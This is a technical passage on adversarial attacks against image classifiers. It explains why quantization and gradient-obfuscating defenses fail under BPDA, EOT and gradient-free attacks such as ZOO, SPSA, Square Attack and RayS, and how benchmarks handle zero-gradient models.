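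Athalye and colleagues attacked the same defense with BPDA. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell to 1% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031, no better than a standard network. With adversarial training, they first reproduced the 80% accuracy under LS-PGA, then reduced it to 30% with their own attack. The adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues, which doesn't use thermometer encoding, kept 47% in the same study, so the encoding had made adversarial training less effective. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of LS-PGA, since a network trained only on weak adversarial examples doesn't learn to resist strong ones.

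The original evaluation contained a sign that LS-PGA was a weak attack. Buckman et al. also tested the encoded network on adversarial examples computed on a standard adversarially trained network. These cut its accuracy to 67%, whereas LS-PGA, with full access to the encoded network, left it at 80%. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, including computing examples on another network, so a well-designed white-box attack should never do worse. The gap meant that LS-PGA was missing adversarial examples for at least 13% of the images.

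### Bit-depth reduction, JPEG and the ICLR 2018 survey

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested simpler forms of quantization on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. One was bit-depth reduction to 3 bits, which leaves eight levels per colour value, as in the calculation above. Another was JPEG compression at quality 75 out of 100, which rounds the strengths of the wave patterns that make up each small block of the image instead of the pixel values.

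The reported protection depended on what the attacker knew. Guo and colleagues trained networks on transformed images and tested them on adversarial examples computed for a different network. All the transformations worked much better than they had without such training. When they computed the examples on the retrained networks themselves, still ignoring the transformation, they judged bit-depth reduction and JPEG to be "weak defenses". They preferred total variation minimization, which reconstructs a smooth image from a random selection of pixels, and image quilting, which rebuilds the image from patches of clean photographs.

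Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation should be both non-differentiable and random, because an attacker who can differentiate through a transformation can include it in the attack. That was true of the attacks of the time, but making adversarial examples harder to find does not eliminate them.

Athalye and colleagues defeated bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression by treating each transformation as the identity function on the backward pass. For total variation minimization and quilting, they also averaged gradients over the random choices. The strongest of these defenses had kept over 60% accuracy at the smallest perturbation Guo and colleagues considered, about 1% of the image's ℓ2 norm. The new attack reduced accuracy to 0% and made the classifier assign every image to a class that the attackers had picked at random.

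Both defenses were in the survey of ICLR 2018 defenses mentioned earlier, in which seven of nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues included every accepted defense that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. The table gives accuracy under their attacks. Where a defense's designers had added adversarial training to a different main idea, the figure is for the defense without that training.

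| Defense | Gradient problem | Dataset | Limit | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, partly stochastic | ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.005 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 5% |
| Random switching-off of units | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 0% |
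| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | ℓ2, 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.015 | 15% |

The local intrinsic dimensionality method detects adversarial examples by their distances to neighbouring inputs, and its designers did not intend it as a complete defense. It missed examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

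The two defenses whose claims held up under attack both train on adversarial examples and leave the gradient usable. The survey is strong evidence against obfuscated gradients in general, but its evidence about quantization is narrower. Among the seven defenses that obfuscate gradients, only thermometer encoding and two of the input transformations quantize the image in a fixed way.

### Rounding inside the network

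A designer can also round the numbers inside a network. *EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) combines one ordinary network with two low-precision ones and chooses the label by a vote of the three. In the CIFAR-10 version, both low-precision networks store their activations (the outputs of their internal units) in 2 bits, so each activation can take only four values. One of these networks stores its weights in 4 bits and the other in 2.

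Rounding the weights only replaces some constants with others. The output still varies smoothly with the image wherever it did before, so this rounding doesn't make the gradient zero. Rounding the activations does, for the same reason as rounding the pixels. Sen and colleagues cite a suggestion that the extra non-linearity from quantization keeps small input changes from altering the output much. But an activation near a threshold, like a pixel near one, jumps by a whole level when the input changes slightly.

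Sen and colleagues reported that on CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged over four attacks rose from 11.58% for a single ordinary network to 26.78% for EMPIR. Most of that gain came from the weaker attacks. Under PGD with 40 iterations at ε = 0.1, EMPIR scored 13.55% and the ordinary network 10.69%. The PGD attack was probably not working well, since it left an undefended network with more than 10% accuracy, while the normally trained network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 0.0% at less than a third of that ε.

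In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-evaluated EMPIR and twelve other defenses. EMPIR's original code already used a BPDA-style gradient estimate, although they had expected to find a blocked gradient. The original attack was weak because Sen and colleagues averaged the gradients of only those networks that voted for the winning class. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the output probabilities of all three networks and ran 100 iterations of PGD on the cross-entropy loss of that average. This objective doesn't quite match the defense, since an attacker needs to fool only two of the three networks, but it still reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031. The original evaluation had reported 13.55% accuracy with changes more than three times as large.

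EMPIR therefore failed as a defense, but showing this did not require fixing a zero gradient that the first evaluation had overlooked. An attack can be too weak even when the evaluator has a usable gradient estimate.

### A recent defense for malware detection

Designers still propose quantization as a defense. In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) applied it to a classifier that uses 2,381 numerical features to decide whether a Windows program is malicious. The classifier runs ten times, each time with different units switched off, and the variance of the ten outputs measures its uncertainty. Features keep 8 bits if the uncertainty is below 0.1, 6 bits if it is between 0.1 and 0.3, and 4 bits if it is higher. For uncertain programs, a second classifier trained on cruder features also contributes to the decision.

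The average success rate of attacks fell from 72.3% to 34.4% with the complete defense, and to 44.5% with adaptive rounding alone. Adversarial training did better, at 28.6%, but required ten times as much computation as the undefended classifier, compared with 1.76 times for the new defense.

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi recognized that gradient masking might explain these figures and ran several tests for it:

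| Attack | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | Gradient-based | 37.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | Gradient-based | 35.2% |
| BPDA with EOT | Adaptive | 31.5% |
| Square Attack | Gradient-free | 24.3% |
| HopSkipJump | Gradient-free | 18.7% |

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi interpret the similar rates as a sign of "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". But BPDA with EOT, the attack designed to handle both the rounding and the randomness, did worse than the standard Carlini–Wagner attack, so it was probably badly tuned. It used at most 50 queries per program, whereas Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for 100 to 10,000 iterations. The gradient-free attacks add little evidence of robustness, because they are usually weaker and could fail even if the defense masks gradients. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi themselves suggest that the defense does well against Carlini–Wagner because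 adaptive quantization causes "gradient disruption", which is close to a description of masking.

These tests were also unlikely to expose a weakness in the design. Coarse rounding applies only when the classifier is uncertain, so an adversarial input that produces a confident wrong answer gets the finest rounding, and the second classifier does not affect the decision. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting for how confident the wrong answer must be, which Chaudhary and Doppalpudi set to zero. The attack therefore aims only for a bare misclassification, where the classifier is most likely to be uncertain.

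Their theoretical argument has the same gap as the intuition behind pixel rounding. They state that rounding to b bits creates a region of radius 2^(7−b) within which small changes have no effect. With 4 bits, the levels are 16 units apart and the radius is 8, but only a value exactly midway between two thresholds has that full radius. If values are spread evenly and the attacker pushes them by 8 units, half of them cross a threshold and each of those moves by 16, so the mean change is again 8.

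The tests establish that attacks can succeed on at least 37.2% of programs. The true rate is unknown but may be much higher, because the same attacks succeeded only 72.3% of the time on average against the undefended classifier, while Chaudhary and Doppalpudi cite earlier work with success rates above 90% on such classifiers.

### How far the failures generalize

An adversarial example is easy to verify, so the low accuracies of thermometer encoding, bit-depth reduction and EMPIR are firm results about those defenses. They suggest but do not prove that all forms of quantization fail, and Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the techniques they broke may still improve robustness. The linear calculation and the argument about clusters give reason to expect further failures on photographs, but both concern rounding individual pixels, and neither is a theorem about deep networks.

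A classifier can have zero input gradients and still be robust. The binarized MNIST networks are one example, and another is easy to construct for CIFAR-10. Suppose we round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 1/255 before passing the image to a strong adversarially trained network. As with Goodfellow's staircase at 255 steps, this leaves stored images unchanged but makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. The perturbation limit is exactly 8/255, so rounding any allowed image gives another allowed image. Rounding an adversarial example for the new model therefore gives one for the original network, so the new model is at least as robust.

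This doesn't contradict the premise of Croce and colleagues, who wrote only of defenses that rely solely on zero gradients. The constructed model's robustness comes from adversarial training, and the rounding makes no meaningful difference. A model whose rounding added a point or two to an already robust network would be harder to reconcile with the premise, since that gain could decide first place on the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues measured a gain of this size, 1.3 points, with eight levels. MeanSparse also appeared to gain about this much, but the gain disappeared once evaluators attacked it with BPDA.

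## Attacks that need no gradient, and why they are weaker

When a model's input gradient is zero, an attacker can still use zeroth-order attacks, which compare the model's outputs on chosen images. Some use the score the model gives each class, and others use only the predicted label. Each run of the model on one image is a query, and researchers usually measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it needs.

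The third premise of Croce and colleagues is that these attacks perform worse than gradient-based ones. This is true for most classifiers, mainly because an image has thousands of values and each query returns very little information about them. The best-known exception is a network whose output has jumps that make its gradients useless.

### Finite differences, one pixel at a time

The most direct substitute for a gradient is to nudge one pixel value up and down and see how the loss responds. *ZOO* (2017) built an attack on this estimate:

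ĝⱼ = ( F(x + h·eⱼ) − F(x − h·eⱼ) ) / 2h

Here F is a loss computed from the model's output scores, and eⱼ is an image that is 1 at value j and 0 everywhere else. On a smooth loss, the error shrinks with the square of h, so *ZOO* sets h to 0.0001.

A tiny probe usually fails when the defense rounds its inputs. With the 8-level quantizer from the previous section, the probe registers a change only if one of the seven thresholds lies between x − h and x + h. For evenly spread values and h = 1/255, the probability is 7 × 2/255, or about 5.5%, which amounts to about 169 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. With the smaller h used in *ZOO*, the probe registers a change for only about four of them.

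For the few values that do register, the estimate is about 18 times the slope of the network behind the quantizer, because the rounded value jumps by 36.4/255 while the formula divides by 2/255. A wider probe, with h = 8/255, works better because it registers every value that an attacker with the usual limit could push across a threshold, which is about 44% of all values.

Whatever the width of the probe, a full gradient takes two queries per pixel value:

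| Colour image | Pixel values | Queries per gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 32×32 (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 6,144 |
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 301,056 |
| 299×299 | 268,203 | 536,406 |

Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one forward and one backward pass, however large the image is. Estimating the gradient with finite differences takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image, so the 100 steps of APGD-CE would take 614,400. AutoAttack limits Square Attack to 5,000 queries, which is too few to estimate even one gradient this way.

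*ZOO* therefore estimates only part of the gradient at a time. It picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates their derivatives with 256 queries, updates those values and picks again. On large images it also searches for a coarse 32×32 pattern and enlarges it to full size, which reduces the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072.

These savings were enough to break undefended networks. On CIFAR-10, *ZOO* and the gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack on which it is modelled both succeeded on every image, but *ZOO*'s perturbations were 11% longer and it took 3.43 minutes per image instead of 0.20. On ImageNet, with 1,500 iterations per image, *ZOO* succeeded on 88.9% of images, compared with 100% for the gradient-based attack, and its perturbations were about three times as long.

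### Random directions and the smoothed gradient

An attacker can also change all the pixels at once in a random direction. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, do this with natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimizing without derivatives. NES replaces the loss F by its average over Gaussian noise of size σ around the image:

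F_σ(x) = E[ F(x + σu) ] = ∫ F(z) · p_σ(z − x) dz

where u is standard Gaussian noise and p_σ is the density of σu. In the integral, x appears only inside the density, which is smooth. The average therefore has a gradient even if F is a staircase:

∇F_σ(x) = (1/σ) · E[ F(x + σu) · u ]

The right-hand side contains only outputs of F, so an attacker can estimate it from queries. Ilyas and colleagues use each random direction together with its opposite, which reduces the noise in the estimate:

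∇F_σ(x) ≈ (1/2nσ) · Σ ( F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ) ) · uᵢ

The attack then takes an ordinary PGD step along the sign of this estimate.

EOT averages the gradients of F at many points. On a quantized model, those gradients are all zero, so their average is too. Averaging the outputs of F instead works because the outputs on either side of a jump differ.

The size of the noise matters as much as the size of the probe did. For a single pixel value passed through the 8-level quantizer, whose steps are 36.4/255 wide, the table gives the slope of the rounded value with respect to the input after averaging over noise. Without rounding, the slope would be 1 everywhere.

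| Noise σ | Slope midway between thresholds | Slope at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6/255 | 0.00003 | 4.0 |
| 8/255 | 0.27 | 1.8 |
| 18.2/255 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

Noise of half a rounding step smooths the quantizer's staircase into almost a straight line. With noise of a tenth of a step, the slope midway between thresholds is still practically zero. But large noise also smooths the network behind the quantizer. At σ = 18.2/255, the estimate describes the model's average loss on images that differ from the original by more than twice the attacker's limit. The attacker may query such images because only the final image has to respect the limit, but the direction that raises this average loss may not be the best one close to the original.

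In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used a closely related method called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). It draws directions v in which each entry is either +1 or −1, and the calculation is otherwise the same. They consider the choice between such methods relatively unimportant.

### How the cost grows with the size of the image

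The ±1 directions of SPSA make it easy to see why random directions are expensive. Suppose the loss is linear near the image, with gradient g. One pair of queries along v gives, for pixel value i,

( F(x + hv) − F(x − hv) ) / 2h · vᵢ = gᵢ + Σ gⱼvⱼvᵢ  (sum over all j other than i)

The sum is zero on average, so the estimate is correct on average. But if all 3,072 entries of g have the same magnitude, the sum's standard deviation is about 55 times the magnitude of the entry the attacker is estimating. Averaging over n directions divides this noise by √n.

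With 50 directions (100 queries), the attacker gets about 55% of the signs right, compared with 50% by guessing. A step along the estimated signs raises the loss by about a tenth as much as a step along the true signs. Getting 84% of the signs right takes about 3,071 directions. On a 224×224 image, 50 directions give the correct sign for only 50.7% of the values.

General results agree with this calculation. Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017), whose analysis Ilyas and colleagues cite, proved that random-direction methods need up to about d times as many iterations as gradient descent, where d is the number of variables. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) gives a bound with the same dependence on d. It bounds the smallest gradient that random search on a smooth loss reaches within T steps. If each update changes all d values by a random sign and the step size is the best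 possible, the bound is proportional to √(d/T), so T must grow in proportion to d to keep the bound fixed. Both results are for general-purpose methods, and an attack can do better if it exploits regularities in images, as *ZOO* does with its coarse pattern.

The extra computation that gradient-free attacks need is a problem for training as well as testing. Adversarial training needs new adversarial examples at every step, and Uesato and colleagues conclude that it would not be viable in its current form for non-differentiable models, because gradient-free optimizers are "orders of magnitude less efficient". A designer who wants to combine adversarial training with rounding must therefore add the rounding after training or train with approximate gradients.

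### Random search

Square Attack, the gradient-free member of AutoAttack, proposes a change and keeps it only if the result is better, without estimating a gradient.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position, with a side length that shrinks over time according to a fixed schedule.
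3. Inside the square, set the change in each colour channel to +ε or −ε at random, and clip the pixels to their valid range.
4. Query the model and compute the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class.
5. Keep the new square if the margin has fallen, and otherwise restore the old values.
6. Stop when the label changes or the queries run out.

With AutoAttack's settings on CIFAR-10, the side of the square shrinks from 29 pixels to 4 over the 5,000 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose values of ±ε because successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually push nearly every pixel to the limit. They chose squares because each filter in a convolutional network covers a small square patch of the image. On ImageNet, their attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack of its kind.

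Large changes also make the attack fairly insensitive to rounding. Switching a value from −8/255 to +8/255 moves it by 16/255, which has about a 44% chance of taking it across one of the 8-level quantizer's thresholds. Even the smallest square, 4 by 4 pixels in three colours, contains 48 values, so about 21 would cross a threshold if all of them switched. Most proposals therefore change the network's input, whereas changing a single pixel by 1/255 usually does not.

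### Attacks that use only the label

If a model returns only a label, its output is a step function, whether or not the model is quantized. A small change to an image far from the decision boundary doesn't change the label, so decision-based attacks work along the boundary, where the label does change.

The first of these, the Boundary Attack by Brendel and colleagues, starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and takes random steps along the decision boundary, keeping those that bring it closer to the original image. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) replaced the random walk with steps in an estimated direction. As *Back in Black* (2021) describes it, the attack adds random noise to the original until the label changes, then uses binary search between the original and the noisy image to find the boundary. It then queries the model on many small random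 changes to the image at the boundary. The changes that produce the wrong label point towards the misclassified side on average, so their average direction approximates the gradient there. The attack steps in that direction, searches for the boundary again and repeats. With equal numbers of queries, HopSkipJumpAttack outperformed the Boundary Attack against several defenses on MNIST.

Rounding the input can distort this estimate. At a point on the boundary of a quantized model, the label usually changes because one pixel value crosses a threshold. If the random changes are much smaller than a rounding step, they reveal only the direction for that pixel.

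*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest, without using local estimates. It considers only directions in which every pixel value moves by the same amount, up or down. The attack starts with all values moving up, then reverses the sign of one block of values at a time, beginning with the whole image as one block and using smaller blocks in stages. It tests each new direction with a single query at the shortest boundary distance found so far. If the model still classifies that image correctly, the attack drops the direction; otherwise, it finds the new distance by binary search. If it runs long enough, the basic version, which reverses single values instead of blocks, ends at a direction that no single reversal can improve, though a very different direction may still be better.

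An attack can need far more queries when it has access only to labels. Ilyas and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet network, aiming for a randomly chosen wrong class with ε = 0.05. With access to all scores, the median successful attack needed 11,550 queries. With labels alone, they replaced the score with the share of noisy copies of an image that the network gave the target label, and the median rose to 2.7 million.

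### How much robustness is overestimated

Croce and Hein provide the most direct evidence on the premise, because they ran Square Attack both alone and as part of AutoAttack on the same models. The table shows the remaining accuracy of some of these models, each named after its defense's first author.

| Network | Dataset and limit | Square Attack alone | All four attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
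| Carmon | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.63% | 59.53% | 7.10 |
| Madry | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.10% | 44.04% | 9.06 |
| Zhang and Xu | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.88% | 36.45% | 30.43 |
| Chan | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.43% | 0.26% | 71.17 |
| Engstrom | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 80.92% | 69.24% | 11.68 |
| Engstrom | ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 46.8% | 27.6% | 19.2 |
| Madry | MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 88.56% | 88.50% | 0.06 |

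Square Attack alone overestimated the robustness of all 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 8/255. The error ranged from 6 to 71 percentage points, with a median of about 10, and depended heavily on the network's design. A leaderboard based on Square Attack would have ranked Chan's network first, although the full set of attacks left it with almost no robustness. Carmon's network, the most robust of the 25, would have come fourth.

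On MNIST, however, Square Attack was the strongest single attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine networks. Gradient-free attacks are not necessarily weaker, but they usually are on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the datasets the benchmark uses to rank models.

These figures also show how admitting zero-gradient models could make the ranking misleading. Suppose someone places the previous section's harmless rounding step, which rounds to multiples of 1/255, in front of Carmon's network. The gradient attacks would then achieve little more than testing random starting points. Square Attack would be unaffected, because on CIFAR-10 it only queries images that the rounding leaves unchanged. The network's score would rise from 59.53% to nearly 66.63%, although its robustness would not meaningfully change.

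More queries narrow the gap but require much more computation. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) ran 40 iterations of SPSA with a batch size of 8,192, or at least 327,680 queries per image. This left an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 64.9% accuracy, compared with 61.1% under PGD. Uesato and colleagues found a similar difference on another adversarially trained network: 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the images. An error of four points is larger than the differences between neighbouring entries at the top of the leaderboard.

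Chen and Gu report that RayS lowered the measured accuracy of some supposedly robust models by up to 28 points compared with PGD, so it is useful for exposing masked gradients. However, according to Croce and colleagues, the robust accuracies on the leaderboard Chen and Gu built with RayS still tend to be too high, even compared with the original papers' evaluations.

### Where gradient-free attacks do better

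All these comparisons involve networks whose gradients are at least partly usable. On a network with badly misleading gradients, gradient-free attacks can be stronger than gradient-based ones. The clearest case is Xiao's k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. Its designers intended it to make gradients useless to attackers, and they reported 52.4% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained version. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, mostly through Square Attack. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%.

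Tramèr and colleagues had predicted that a gradient-free attack would work. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They plotted the loss along a random direction, and within a 0.1% change to the input it stayed roughly constant, jumped, then levelled off again. The gradient at a point describes only the flat stretch around that point, so it misses the jumps, where most of the change in loss occurs.

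Tramèr and colleagues averaged over many plateaus. At each of 100 steps, they estimated the local slope from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255. They quote a claimed accuracy of 50.0% for the adversarially trained network, which the attack reduced to 0.16%. A version without adversarial training fell to 0%. Their text describes the estimate as finite differences, but the printed formula averages gradients. The distinction would matter for a quantized model, on which only finite differences could work.

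The result shows that gradient-free attacks are not always weaker, and Tramèr and colleagues add that even label-only attacks can match gradient-based ones if they run until they converge. But a standard gradient-free attack can still make a defense look much more robust than it is. Square Attack alone, with its normal budget, had left 20.44% accuracy, and reducing that to almost zero took a special attack that evaluated the model two million times per image.

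Uesato and colleagues had similar success with defenses that block the gradient. For ordinary networks behind JPEG compression, SPSA reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 15% to 0% at ε = 2/255. It reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to 10%, close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues reached with BPDA. Because PixelDefend was so slow to run, Uesato and colleagues suspected that a longer attack would find more adversarial examples. These networks had little robustness to begin with, and an attack that can expose this may still be too imprecise to rank networks whose accuracy under attack differs by a point or two.

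### A trivial defense against fixed attacks

Gradient-free attacks have blind spots of their own, and a defender can exploit them with very little effort. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which attackers could use any image that people would label unambiguously. Before the contest, they ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks: SPSA, the Boundary Attack, and a search over rotations and shifts of the image. To show that passing the warm-up proved little, they wrote a defense that takes two steps around an ordinary network:

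1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 13/255, to the image.
2. Return 1 for the class with the highest score and 0 for every other class.

The second step stops SPSA. A random change to the image rarely alters the winning class, so both queries in a pair return the same output and the estimated slope is zero. The step would also severely weaken Square Attack, because the margin would stay at 1 until the label changed. The attack would reject every square that didn't immediately change the label, so it could never build on small improvements.

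The noise stops the Boundary Attack because it moves the boundary slightly from one query to the next, so the attack can't follow it. Neither step affects the search over rotations and shifts, because that search tries many versions of the image and needs no information from the ones that fail.

Croce and colleagues refer to this defense when they explain their restrictions. It violates two of them, because its output has a zero gradient and its forward pass is random. It fools fixed attacks of both main kinds, so a rule would still have been necessary even if AutoAttack had included more gradient-free attacks. But anyone who reads the code can defeat the defense by attacking the network's original scores, which are still differentiable, and averaging over the noise.

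## How BPDA works and why it is hard to standardize

An attacker who has a defense's code can use BPDA, a gradient attack that replaces only the part of the gradient computation that fails. One step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary PGD, far less than estimating a gradient from queries. But someone has to choose the replacement, and a bad choice can make a weak defense look strong.

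### Real forward pass, approximate backward pass

Write the defended model as f(g(x)), where g is the preprocessing step that blocks the gradient and f is an ordinary network. BPDA needs a surrogate function r, which is differentiable and behaves roughly like g. The attack by Athalye and colleagues then repeats these steps:

1. Compute u = g(x + δ) with the real preprocessing.
2. Run the network on u and compute the loss L.
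3. Propagate backwards through the network to obtain ∂L/∂u at this u.
4. Continue backwards through r instead of g, which gives the estimate below.
5. Take a PGD step with this estimate and clip the result as usual.

∂L/∂xⱼ ≈ Σᵢ (∂rᵢ/∂xⱼ) · (∂L/∂uᵢ)

The attacker checks the final label on the real model, so a poor surrogate can make the attack miss adversarial examples but can't make it report false ones.

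BPDA can replace any layer of the network. Athalye and colleagues note that this includes a differentiable layer whose gradient is not useful.

### Why the identity function suits rounding

The simplest surrogate is the identity, r(x) = x. Its derivative is 1, so the attacker computes the network's gradient at the preprocessed image and applies it unchanged to the original image. This is the straight-through estimator, named in earlier work on training networks with discontinuous units. Athalye and colleagues justify this approximation for any preprocessing whose output stays close to its input.

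For rounding, there is a more precise justification. Let s be the distance between neighbouring levels, and add random noise, spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, before rounding. A pixel that lies a fraction t of the way from level a to level a + s now rounds up with probability t and down with probability 1 − t. Its average rounded value is

(1 − t)·a + t·(a + s) = a + t·s = x

With eight levels, for example, a pixel at 50 on the 0 to 255 scale lies 37% of the way from 36.4 to 72.9. It rounds to 72.9 in 37% of cases and to 36.4 otherwise, so the average is 50. The averaged quantizer returns its input unchanged, so its slope is 1 everywhere. The surrogate replaces the staircase's slope at a point, which is zero, with its slope over a whole step.

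The BPDA estimate equals the gradient of the noise-averaged output if the classifier is linear, but only approximates it for a deep network, because BPDA evaluates the network's gradient at one rounded image instead of averaging over many.

Suppose the estimate for the pixel at 50 is positive and the step size is 2/255. The attack moves the pixel to 52 and then 54, and the network's input doesn't change. The third step takes the pixel to 56, past the threshold at 54.6, and the rounded value jumps to 72.9.

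BPDA also pushes pixels that cannot reach a threshold, such as one at 40. This does not weaken the attack under the ℓ∞ limit, where every pixel has its own allowance, but under the ℓ2 limit all pixels share one allowance, so moving these pixels leaves less for the others. Consider a linear classifier whose 3,072 weights all have the same size, with evenly spread pixel values, eight levels and the benchmark's ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The identity surrogate moves every value by about 2.3/255 and lowers the margin by as much, on average, as it would without rounding. With the same allowance, an attacker could instead move only the 700 or so values that lie within 8.3/255 of a threshold in the harmful direction, and lower the margin 3.6 times as much. Rounding would therefore make this classifier less robust, and an evaluation using BPDA with the identity surrogate would miss the effect.

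### A surrogate for thermometer encoding

The identity is not available for thermometer encoding, because the output is a string of l digits, in which digit k is 1 if the value x exceeds k/l. Athalye and colleagues used the surrogate

rₖ(x) = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

With ten levels, a value of 0.66 gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding these up produces the correct code, 1111110000. The definition therefore requires a ceiling, but the 2018 paper prints "floor" here, which would turn every digit into 0.

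The derivative of rₖ is 1 for digits that are on and 0 for digits that are off, so the estimated gradient for a pixel is the sum of the loss derivatives for the digits that are on. This estimate is crude because it can omit the digits that an attack can change. For example, if ε is 0.031, a pixel at 0.68 can rise to 0.711, which turns digit 7 on, but it cannot fall far enough to turn any digit off. Digit 7 is the only digit that can change, yet the estimate uses only digits 1 to 6.

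The attack still reduced the encoding's accuracy to 0% when the network had no adversarial training, perhaps because a trained network reacts similarly to neighbouring digits. A smooth S-shaped curve centred on each threshold would also be a reasonable surrogate and would include digit 7. The definition of BPDA gives no reason to prefer either surrogate.

### Why the forward pass must stay real

BPDA uses the surrogate only on the backward pass. Using it on both passes would be simpler, because the attacker could run ordinary PGD on the modified model, but Athalye and colleagues found that this was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding.

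If r is used on both the forward and backward passes, PGD attacks a different model, f(r(x)). If r is the identity, this model is the network without its defense, and the attack gets no information about which changes the real preprocessing removes. For example, raising a pixel from 50 to 54 would change the undefended network's input, but rounding would remove that change. With thermometer encoding, a network trained only on zeros and ones would receive fractions such as 0.56 and 0.46. Its gradient at such inputs may have little relation to its gradient at real codes.

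The difference disappears for a linear classifier, because its gradient is the same at every input. A deep network's gradient depends on the input, and BPDA computes it at the image the network actually receives, so the approximation affects only one factor of the chain rule.

### The choices left to the evaluator

The library described in *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) automates the replacement with a BPDA wrapper. The wrapper takes a defense and a substitute function, and returns a module that uses the defense in the forward pass and the substitute in the backward pass. This takes one line of code when the substitute is the identity function. The user still has to supply the substitute function or its derivative.

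The evaluator must also decide which operations the approximation should replace in the backward pass. A defense may consist of several operations, only one of which blocks the gradient. Replacing all of them is easy, but it discards exact derivatives that the attacker could have used.

The number of steps matters more in BPDA than in ordinary PGD, because each step uses a slightly wrong direction and the errors take many steps to average out. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it converged. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which proposes a new way to clean images before classification, reports BPDA attacks with 20 and 200 steps and calls these numbers sufficient.

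If the defense is random, the evaluator has to add EOT and decide how many random draws to average at each step. Computing time is proportional to the number of steps multiplied by the number of draws, so an evaluator with limited time has to choose between more steps and more draws. *PurSAMERE* avoids the need for EOT in its deterministic test by fixing the random seed and giving it to the attacker.

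For defenses that only round pixels to evenly spaced levels, a benchmark could fix the BPDA settings in advance, at least under the ℓ∞ limit. It would use the identity surrogate, a fixed number of steps and no EOT. The difficulty that Croce and colleagues describe arises because submissions can contain any preprocessing, including some that looks like rounding but defeats the identity surrogate.

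### A surrogate that reverses the attack

Suppose a defender rounds the image and then inverts it, as in a photographic negative:

g(x) = 1 − T(x)

where T is the rounding function. The defender trains the network on these negatives, so inversion costs little or no accuracy. It adds no robustness either, because an attacker who knows about it can push every pixel the other way.

Averaged over noise, the slope of g is −1. The identity surrogate has a slope of +1, so the BPDA estimate has the right size but the wrong sign for every pixel. For example, a pixel at 60 on the 0 to 255 scale rounds to 72.9, and after inversion the network receives 182.1. If the network's loss rises when this input gets darker, the attack darkens the original pixel to 52. That rounds to 36.4, so the network receives a brighter value, 218.6.

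For a linear classifier, the correct surrogate, r(x) = 1 − x, lowers the margin by ε · Σ |wⱼ| on average, as with plain rounding. The identity surrogate raises the margin by the same amount, so the attack increases the classifier's confidence in the correct class, and more steps or a larger ε increase it further. An evaluator would record a robust accuracy close to the accuracy on unaltered images.

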